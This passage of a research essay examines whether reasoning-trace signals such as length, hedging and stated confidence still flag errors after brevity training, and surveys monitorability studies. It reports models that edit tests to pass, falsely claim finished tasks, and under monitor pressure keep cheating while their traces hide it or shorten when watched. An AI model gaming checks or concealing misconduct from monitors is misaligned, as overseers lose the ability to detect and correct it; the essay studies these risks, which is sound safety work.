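| Change | Right traces (tokens) | Wrong traces (tokens) | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,000, 3,000, 5,000, 8,000 | 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 | 0.75 |
| Cap of 3,000 | 2,000, 3,000, 3,000, 3,000 | 3,000, 3,000, 3,000 | 0.625 |
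| Cap of 2,000 | 2,000, 2,000, 2,000, 2,000 | 2,000, 2,000, 2,000 | 0.5 |
| Padding removed from right traces | 2,000, 3,000, 3,000, 3,000 | 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 | 1 |

With a cap of 2,000 tokens, all 12 wrong-right pairs are ties, so length carries no information. In the last row, removing 2,000 and 5,000 tokens of needless checking from the two longest right traces makes every wrong trace longer than every right one.

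In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), 99.45% of Llama 2 13B's responses to one set of long factual questions reached the 256-token limit, so the researchers couldn't compare its answers by length. This is close to the capped case, although the limit applied when the model was answering, not during training. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) reports that cutting traces off with a hard cap during training quickly destroyed accuracy on AIME.

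*SmartThinker* (2026) uses a penalty closer to the last row. It estimates a suitable length for each problem and penalizes only correct attempts that exceed it. This could make length a clearer signal, but the model has no correctness label while it reasons. If it learns to stop checking in general, its wrong traces will shrink too.

A token count doesn't show whether a model has dropped padding or just stopped reasoning earlier. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) raises this problem and compares paired runs of the same question after equal amounts of reasoning. Yi and colleagues have some evidence that ShorterBetter removed padding, since the share of the output after the first correct answer fell by 15% to 20% on four benchmarks. But they looked only at questions the model got right both before and after training, so this doesn't show what happened to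 its failures.

### What happens during training

No published study appears to report the AUROC of trace length before and after training with a length penalty. Wang, Deng and colleagues came closest by tracking the correlation between length and correctness among eight attempts at the same problem. They tested two kinds of penalty at three strengths each. One sets fixed length limits, and the other compares each attempt with the others in its group.

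In every case, the correlation started negative, meaning shorter attempts were more often right, and then moved toward zero. Stronger penalties shortened the traces faster but also lowered accuracy faster. The researchers interpret this as training first removing redundant text and then starting to remove useful reasoning. If training made the correlation positive, shorter traces would more often be wrong, and a rule that flags long traces would pick out wrong answers less often than chance.

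The 8,192-token limit may explain part of this trend. Before training, the Qwen3 models averaged more than 12,000 tokens on AIME problems, so many early attempts at hard problems probably hit the limit and counted as wrong. As traces shortened, fewer attempts would have hit the limit, and that source of negative correlation would have faded even if nothing else changed. Recomputing the correlation without the cut-off attempts would show how much of the trend remains.

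ICR produced shorter traces than plain GRPO, but the correlation stayed more negative than under the length penalties. Adding ICR to one of the penalties also kept the correlation more negative than that penalty did alone. The strength of the link therefore seems to depend on how developers shorten traces as well as by how much, though ICR also shortened traces less than most of the penalties did.

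Althoubi's comparison of Qwen3 with reasoning mode on and off also suggests that length can stay informative when responses are short, as long as it still varies from one problem to the next. On MATH-500, turning reasoning off cut the 8B model's average response from 5,251 to 1,200 tokens and the 32B model's from 4,376 to 878, but the AUROC of length fell by at most 0.03. However, switching modes isn't the same as training under a penalty.

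Training for brevity may also shift token probabilities. *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (2025) argues that compressing a trace inherently lowers its entropy. A model trained to be brief could look more certain without being more accurate, so an entropy cutoff set before that training might let more errors through.

### Confidence at different effort settings

Changing a model's effort setting is an easier experiment than retraining it. In *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, OpenAI's gpt-oss models did better overall at high effort than at medium, but they also spent more tokens on the questions they got wrong. A long trace was therefore still a bad sign, and should be interpreted separately from the effort setting.

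Studies disagree on how reasoning effort affects calibration. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), gpt-oss-120b graded students' answers and stated its confidence. Its calibration error varied by at most 0.009 across low, medium and high effort. Its accuracy varied by at most 1.2 percentage points, so this task probably benefited little from extra reasoning.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong at every reasoning setting. Calibration error on these questions rose with deeper reasoning, meaning that the models became more confident in their wrong answers. It rose by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for Claude from the low to the high setting.

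The change was larger in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), where Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted how confident experts were in scientific statements. On climate statements, its overconfidence rose from 6% with no reasoning to 21.3% with a 384-token budget. On statements about cancer risks, it rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with a 320-token budget. The result may not carry over to ordinary questions, because the right answer in this task is itself a level of confidence. None of these studies reports how well trace length separated right answers from wrong ones at each setting.

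### Fewer admissions that a question has no answer

Training for brevity can also make other warnings less frequent, such as a model saying that it lacks the information to answer. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained to be brief with their originals on questions that the accompanying text didn't answer. The original DeepScaleR-1.5B pointed out the missing answer 51.0% of the time, while two versions trained with L1 did so 34.6% and 36.6% of the time. Asking the original model to be concise lowered the rate only to 48.8%.

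The rate fell less, if at all, in larger models. With L1 training, a 7B model's rate fell from 60.2% to between 56% and 59%, while Qwen3-8B's rose slightly from 75.8%. But the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-8B answered safely fell from 68.8% to about 58%. Brevity may not be the cause, because any further training can change a model's behavior, and other ways of shortening Qwen3-8B's output had different effects.

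The loss matters because an unusually long trace can also be a sign of a missing fact. If training shortens the trace and makes the model less likely to mention the problem, the user loses both warnings. Zeng, Chen and colleagues didn't compare trace lengths on answerable and unanswerable questions, so it's unclear whether an unusually long trace still signaled a missing fact after training.

### Longer traces are easier to monitor

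A trace is also text that someone can read for signs of misconduct, and a shorter one may leave those signs out. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2025) studied how well another language model could read traces for this purpose. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a particular property of a model's behavior, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task or relied on a hint.

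Their main score multiplies two rates:

score = share of true cases flagged × share of other cases not flagged.

A monitor that flags 80% of true cases and leaves 90% of the other cases unflagged scores 0.72. Guessing at random scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0. Unlike F1, the score doesn't change just because one model misbehaves more often than another. The researchers adjusted it for tests that add something to the prompt, such as a hint, because a model might have chosen the hinted answer anyway.

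They ran 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, mostly with GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. As they raised a model's effort setting, its traces grew longer and monitorability generally improved. A monitor that saw only the trace did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answers. With short traces, monitorability was generally quite low.

This doesn't conflict with the link between long traces and errors. That link holds within one effort setting, while Guan and colleagues mostly compare averages across settings.

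Trace length doesn't help much when misconduct takes no reasoning. In one environment, the model's tools failed and it could falsely claim to have finished the task. The monitor missed many of these lies, probably because the model didn't need to plan them in its trace.

OpenAI also trained a family of models of different sizes and ran each at several effort settings. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that a developer could run a smaller model at higher effort instead of a large model at low effort. The smaller model can reach similar ability and be easier to monitor, but it needs more computation to answer and may take longer. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax". The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and one mid-sized model didn't fit the trend.

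Monitorability also rose and fell with the number of reasoning tokens during two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs. It increased early in both and then stayed mostly steady, apart from a notable dip midway through training for GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Guan and colleagues warn that a length penalty could teach a model to leave out anything it doesn't need for its final answer, including information a monitor needs.

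Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a length penalty on gpt-oss-120b in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. A language model gave each trace two ratings from 0 to 4, one for how fully it contained the reasoning behind the answer and one for how easily a person could follow it. The trace's score was the square root of the product of the two ratings. The table shows average scores as training shortened the traces.

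| Benchmark | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The declines are steady but modest, and smallest on MMLU-Pro. These scores measure how complete and readable the traces are, so they don't show how many more cases of misconduct a monitor would miss.

Anwar and colleagues then trained the shortened model to make its traces more informative about its answers. For each prompt, they sampled several traces and answers, then compared each answer's probability after its own trace with its average probability across all the traces. If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.4 on average, the trace adds a lot of information about the answer. If both are 0.8, the trace adds nothing to what the prompt already provides. The reward is the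 logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities, divided by the answer's length. A separate constraint discourages the model from giving old wording a new, private meaning.

On GPQA-Diamond, this recovered 56.3% of the lost score while keeping 80.2% of the token savings. On AIME, it recovered only 23.6% and kept 72.5% of the savings. Some of what the length penalty removed could therefore be restored while keeping most of the token savings, at least on questions similar to those used in the training.

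## Would the signals survive training against them?

A length penalty is meant to save tokens, but as a side effect it changes what trace length indicates. Developers could also train against a warning sign on purpose, by lowering the reward when a trace contains many hedges, keeps switching approach or looks suspicious to a monitor. They would hope for a model that gets into trouble less often. But the penalty depends only on the signs in the trace, so a model can avoid it just as well by having the same trouble and showing less of it.

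### Two ways to lower a trouble score

Suppose the reward is

reward = c − λs,

where c is 1 if the answer passes the checker and 0 if it doesn't, s is the trouble score, and λ sets how much the score matters. A mistake that never happened and a mistake that the trace leaves out both give a low s, and the formula treats them alike.

Reinforcement learning makes a model do more of whatever earned a reward in its own attempts, so the effect of penalizing open cheating depends on what else the model already does. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a coding task with tests it can tamper with. It cheats and says so in its reasoning trace in 70 attempts, cheats without mentioning it in 5, and solves the task honestly in 25. If a monitor flags every open cheat and those attempts earn nothing, 25 of the 30 rewarded attempts are honest, and training mostly teaches honest work. On a harder task,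 the model might cheat openly in 94 attempts, cheat silently in 5, and solve the task honestly in 1. Five of the six rewarded attempts are then silent cheats, so the same penalty mostly teaches the model to cheat silently.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that the mix of good and bad behavior left after such training depends on which is easier to learn and which gets more reward.

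Training against these signals is more likely to produce real improvement when the model can already do the task properly some of the time, and more likely to hide the problem when the signal is a matter of wording. A model can stop writing "maybe" without becoming any surer of its answer, but it can't drop a long calculation that it needs. Trace length falls in between, since a model that is stuck can stop and guess.

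Developers can also apply this pressure without meaning to. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used their monitor to find loopholes in training tasks and then closed them. This leaves open the loopholes that the model exploits without mentioning them, and training could gradually reinforce those. The researchers found no evidence that this had happened. They also list length penalties as an indirect pressure, because a model might respond by doing more of its reasoning internally.

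### Training against unproductive reflection

The closest direct test on signs of ordinary confusion is *Know When to Stop*, the Capital One study that found more recalculation in wrong traces than in right ones of similar length. It tracks repetition, hedging, abandoned approaches, contradictions, recalculation, and unusual length for the problem. The largest gap it reports is for abandoned approaches, which were 4.1 to 4.3 times as common in wrong traces as in right ones.

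According to the paper's appendix, that figure covers only the word "alternatively" and comes from raw counts not adjusted for length. Per 100 words, hedging was about equally frequent in right and wrong traces. The frequency of recalculation differed much more. In the shortest fifth of traces, it occurred 14.6 times per 100 words in wrong traces and 4.9 times in right ones.

The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model with a method called DASH, which rewards or penalizes parts of a trace based on the answers the model states along the way, not on the markers themselves. Suppose the model states 12, then the correct answer, 15, then confirms 15, and finally goes back to 12. Plain GRPO would make every token in this trace less probable, because the final answer is wrong. DASH mildly rewards the text before the first answer, fully rewards the stretch that leads from 12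 to 15, gives less credit for the confirmation, and penalizes only the stretch that leads back to 12.

The table shows accuracy for the same model after each kind of training. Dr. GRPO is the corrected version of GRPO that doesn't divide by response length.

| Training | Average of four mathematics benchmarks | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.65% | 46.1% |
| GRPO | 56.95% | 45.4% |
| GRPO with a bonus for short right answers | 56.88% | 45.9% |
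| GRPO with DASH | 57.48% | 47.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 58.13% | 50.3% |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 59.45% | 47.5% |

DASH added 0.5 points to GRPO's average and 1.3 to Dr. GRPO's. But it lowered Dr. GRPO's accuracy by 2.8 points on AIME 2025, the benchmark where models most often abandoned a right answer, even though the researchers say DASH helps most where that happens often.

The markers changed more than the accuracy did. Adding DASH to Dr. GRPO cut abandoned approaches from 1.80 to 1.07 per trace and hedges from 0.61 to 0.53 per 100 tokens, while average length stayed the same. The paper doesn't report whether the remaining markers still separated right answers from wrong ones, which anyone using them as a warning would need to know.

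After training, abandoned approaches fell by 41% on average, but errors fell by only 3%, from about 41.9% to 40.6% of answers. Someone who flagged every trace with two or more abandoned approaches would flag fewer traces, and would probably miss errors that the same rule used to catch. The rule would catch as many errors as before only if abandoned approaches had disappeared mainly from right answers, which the averages don't show.

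DASH may have changed what contradictions indicate. They had been somewhat more common in wrong traces, and DASH raised them from 0.85 to 0.96 per trace. The researchers interpret this increase as better error-checking. Consistent with that, right answers after DASH contained about twice as many contradictions that the model noticed and resolved as right answers after GRPO (0.92 against 0.47 per trace). On AIME 2025, however, contradictions rose by a third while accuracy fell, so some of the increase may reflect confusion.

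Because the markers weren't part of the reward, the model had no direct incentive to reword its doubts. But it could still hide changes of mind. DASH doesn't penalize the text before the first stated answer if every answer in the trace is wrong, so a model that reaches 15, never states it as an answer and ends on 12 avoids the penalty. Counting stated answers before and after training would show whether the model learned to do this.

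A signal can also shift when training doesn't target it. In one comparison run, a bonus for short correct answers lowered the model's entropy to about 0.21 without improving its average accuracy over plain GRPO.

### Penalizing visible intent

Baker and colleagues tested the hiding problem directly. They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks in which it could edit the tests it was supposed to pass. An attempt counted as cheating if the program passed the tests but failed once the researchers undid the edits. Another model, GPT-4o, looked for signs of cheating by reading only the trace.

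Under ordinary training, the model learned to cheat often and its reasoning traces showed this openly, so by halfway through training the monitor caught nearly every case. The researchers then changed the reward so that an attempt had to pass the tests without setting off the monitor. The model cheated less and produced more genuine solutions, but it still cheated at a substantial rate. The monitor caught almost none of this remaining cheating, and the traces read like ordinary planning.

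The penalty helped early in training, when the penalized model solved more tasks honestly and cheated no more than the unpenalized one. To make the comparison fair, the researchers let both models retry up to 32 times until the monitor accepted a trace. About a quarter of the way through training, cheating among the accepted solutions rose quickly for the penalized model but stayed low for the other. A developer could in principle stop before that point, but finding it requires a reliable measure of cheating that doesn't depend on the trace, and such a measure often isn't available outside experiments like this.

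These were simple hacks, and the monitor saw none of the model's actions. Editing a test takes little planning, so the model could do it just as well without mentioning it in the trace. Baker and colleagues expect complicated hacks to be harder to hide, because the model may have to reason about them in writing.

A Google experiment shows a milder version of the same effect. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's reasoning. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related words in the reasoning became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks at the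 end, so the signal had become weaker but not useless.

A small amount of pressure may do no measurable harm. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning traces of several models during training. Its analyses showed no clear loss of monitorability, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure of this kind would reduce monitorability. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

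### Penalizing low effort

Wang and colleagues expect the same outcome for TRACE, which scores how early in a trace the model could already earn its reward. They predict that models penalized for high scores during training would learn hacks that work only with the full trace, but they left the experiment to future work.

In the earlier example, the cheating model scored 0.95 and the honest one 0.33. If the cheating model learned to produce the rewarded answer only near the end, its average rewards at the five cuts might be 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, for a score of 0.25. It would then look more honest than the honest model, even though its answer still came from the loophole.

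Honest answers to easy questions also get high TRACE scores, so penalizing high scores would push the model to withhold answers it already had. How early the model answers would then become a worse measure of effort on every kind of question.

### How freely can a model shape its trace?

A model needs some control over the text of its trace to hide trouble. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) measured this control with more than 13,000 tasks. Each combined a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain keywords or writing only in lowercase. A model's controllability is the share of its traces that follow the instruction.

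The 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. The difficulty was specific to reasoning. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, a summary of the same study, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% of the time in its final output. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly.

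Larger models had somewhat more control. Longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning both reduced it. One 7-billion-parameter model lost more than 90% of its controllability while training on mathematics. At the time, this was a reason to think ordinary training would keep traces honest enough to be useful.

Newer results are much less reassuring. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quotes figures for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Astra followed the instructions in 60.9% of them. Two earlier models did so far less often: GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7% of its traces and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. Comparing traces of similar length matters because a model with shorter traces has fewer chances to slip. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reports the same pattern in gpt-oss-20b after training it for more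 control over its reasoning. The trained model's shorter traces explained part of its advantage, but it also followed instructions more often than the original at the same length.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, reports that reinforcement learning can raise controllability, as can training on text written by other models. The March result, which seems to contradict this, was a decline in one small model trained only on mathematics. Broader training may include many tasks that reward following detailed instructions, and that skill could carry over to the trace. Neither result alone shows how training will affect the next model's controllability.

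Control is also only an indirect measure, because a model that can avoid a keyword in its trace when asked won't necessarily hide misconduct there when nobody asks. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) calls it an open question whether more controllable models are harder to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra controls its trace better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is also less likely to include incriminating information in it.

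A model can control the length of its reasoning. OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak, quoted in the Astra commentary, wrote that Astra can shorten its traces disproportionately when it knows a monitor is reading them. Someone who learned the normal trace length for a task from unmonitored runs could then misread the monitored ones. Korbak added that OpenAI found no evidence of successful evasion on tasks that Astra couldn't do without written reasoning.

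### Solving problems without writing

If a model needs its reasoning trace to reach the answer, it can't cut or disguise much of the trace without losing reward. It has more freedom to do so if it can do the same work internally, even if its control over wording is no better. Models are becoming able to do more of this work internally.

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate is rough because Astra solves nearly everything in some of the available test sets, so measuring it properly will require longer tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated about 30 minutes on mathematics, according to the Astra commentary, but warned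 that the model may have seen some of the problems in training.

OpenAI's November study found that models with lower perplexity solve more problems without a reasoning trace. Perplexity, measured here before any reasoning training, reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles further evidence for the same relationship. Developers lower perplexity because doing so makes models better at almost everything, so they are unlikely to stop for the sake of longer traces.

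Trace length is a weaker measure of effort when a model can do some steps internally. Suppose three problems take 4, 8 and 12 steps, and a model writes 100 tokens per step. If it has to write every step, the traces are 400, 800 and 1,200 tokens long, and length ranks the problems correctly. If it can do the first ten steps of any problem internally, it needs 0, 0 and 200 tokens, so length no longer distinguishes the 4-step problem from the 8-step one. The model may still write something for both, but the amount then depends on habits from training. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about tasks a model can solve without written reasoning, where a long trace becomes a justification after the fact.

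Doubt could also become harder to see if a model weighs two answers internally and writes only the one it settled on, because the trace would contain no words like "maybe" to count. Sampling several answers to the same question would still reveal the doubt if the answers differed.

Changes in architecture make token counts even harder to interpret. Astra uses recurrent depth, which passes a token through some of the same layers more than once, so each token can involve more computation. A 1,000-token trace from such a model doesn't represent the same amount of work as one from an older model. If the number of passes varied from token to token, the count would be unreliable even within one model. According to the Astra commentary, OpenAI uses only a little recurrent depth and considers its effect on monitorability minimal so far. OpenAI attributes the decline in monitorability mainly to higher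 general ability, while the commentary argues that the decline is too large to be explained by ability alone.

The trend extends beyond one developer's tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from pre-release testing that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. OpenAI's November study calls its two measures, how well a model can control its reasoning trace and how capable it is without one, imperfect proxies, but concludes from them that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

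### Rewarding informative traces

Training can also make traces more informative. Anwar and colleagues' method partly restored traces that a length penalty had made less complete. They also tried it on a model that had learned to hide cheating. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to pass visible tests on short Python problems while avoiding a monitor, and picked a version that often cheated and rarely showed it. They then rewarded traces that helped predict the model's output. The table shows the results with and without the method's constraint against private meanings.

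| Model | Programs that cheated | Programs that were genuinely correct | Cheats the monitor caught | Other programs it flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Informative traces, no constraint | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Informative traces with constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Without the constraint, cheating fell the most, but only about 31% of programs either cheated or were correct. Most of the rest presumably failed even the visible tests, so cheating fell partly because the model had become worse at the task. With the constraint, genuine solutions more than quadrupled.

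The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheats. Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of programs to about 17%, mainly because the model cheated less and partly because it became more open about cheating. Neither cheating nor the monitor was part of the reward, so the model had no particular detector to avoid. In a separate test on science questions, the same training did not meaningfully increase the model's control over its trace once the researchers accounted for length.

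### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another option is to stop relying on by-products such as length and train the model to report its own uncertainty, as Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025. A simple reward of this kind is

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model states, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a forecast was from the outcome.

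Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 0.6, its expected reward is 0.6 − (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²) = 0.36. If it states 0.99, the expected reward drops to about 0.21. In general, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability p, which gives p². Hiding doubt therefore lowers the model's expected reward, whereas it would raise the reward under a penalty on hedges.

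The separate c term is also necessary. With the squared term alone, a model could earn the highest possible reward by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating zero confidence. With c included, that strategy earns 0, and any answer with a chance of being right earns more.

The reward also favors telling good answers from bad ones, which calibration alone doesn't require. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 90% chance of being right and half have a 50% chance. Reporting 0.7 every time is perfectly calibrated and earns 0.49 on average, while reporting 0.9 for the first half and 0.5 for the second earns 0.53.

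The protection depends on the accuracy of the checker that supplies c. If the checker accepts a loophole, a cheating answer counts as right, and the model learns to report high confidence in it. Confidence trained this way could replace length as a warning of ordinary mistakes, but it would not warn of reward hacking that the checker misses. The reward also does not guarantee accurate confidence on questions unlike those used in training.
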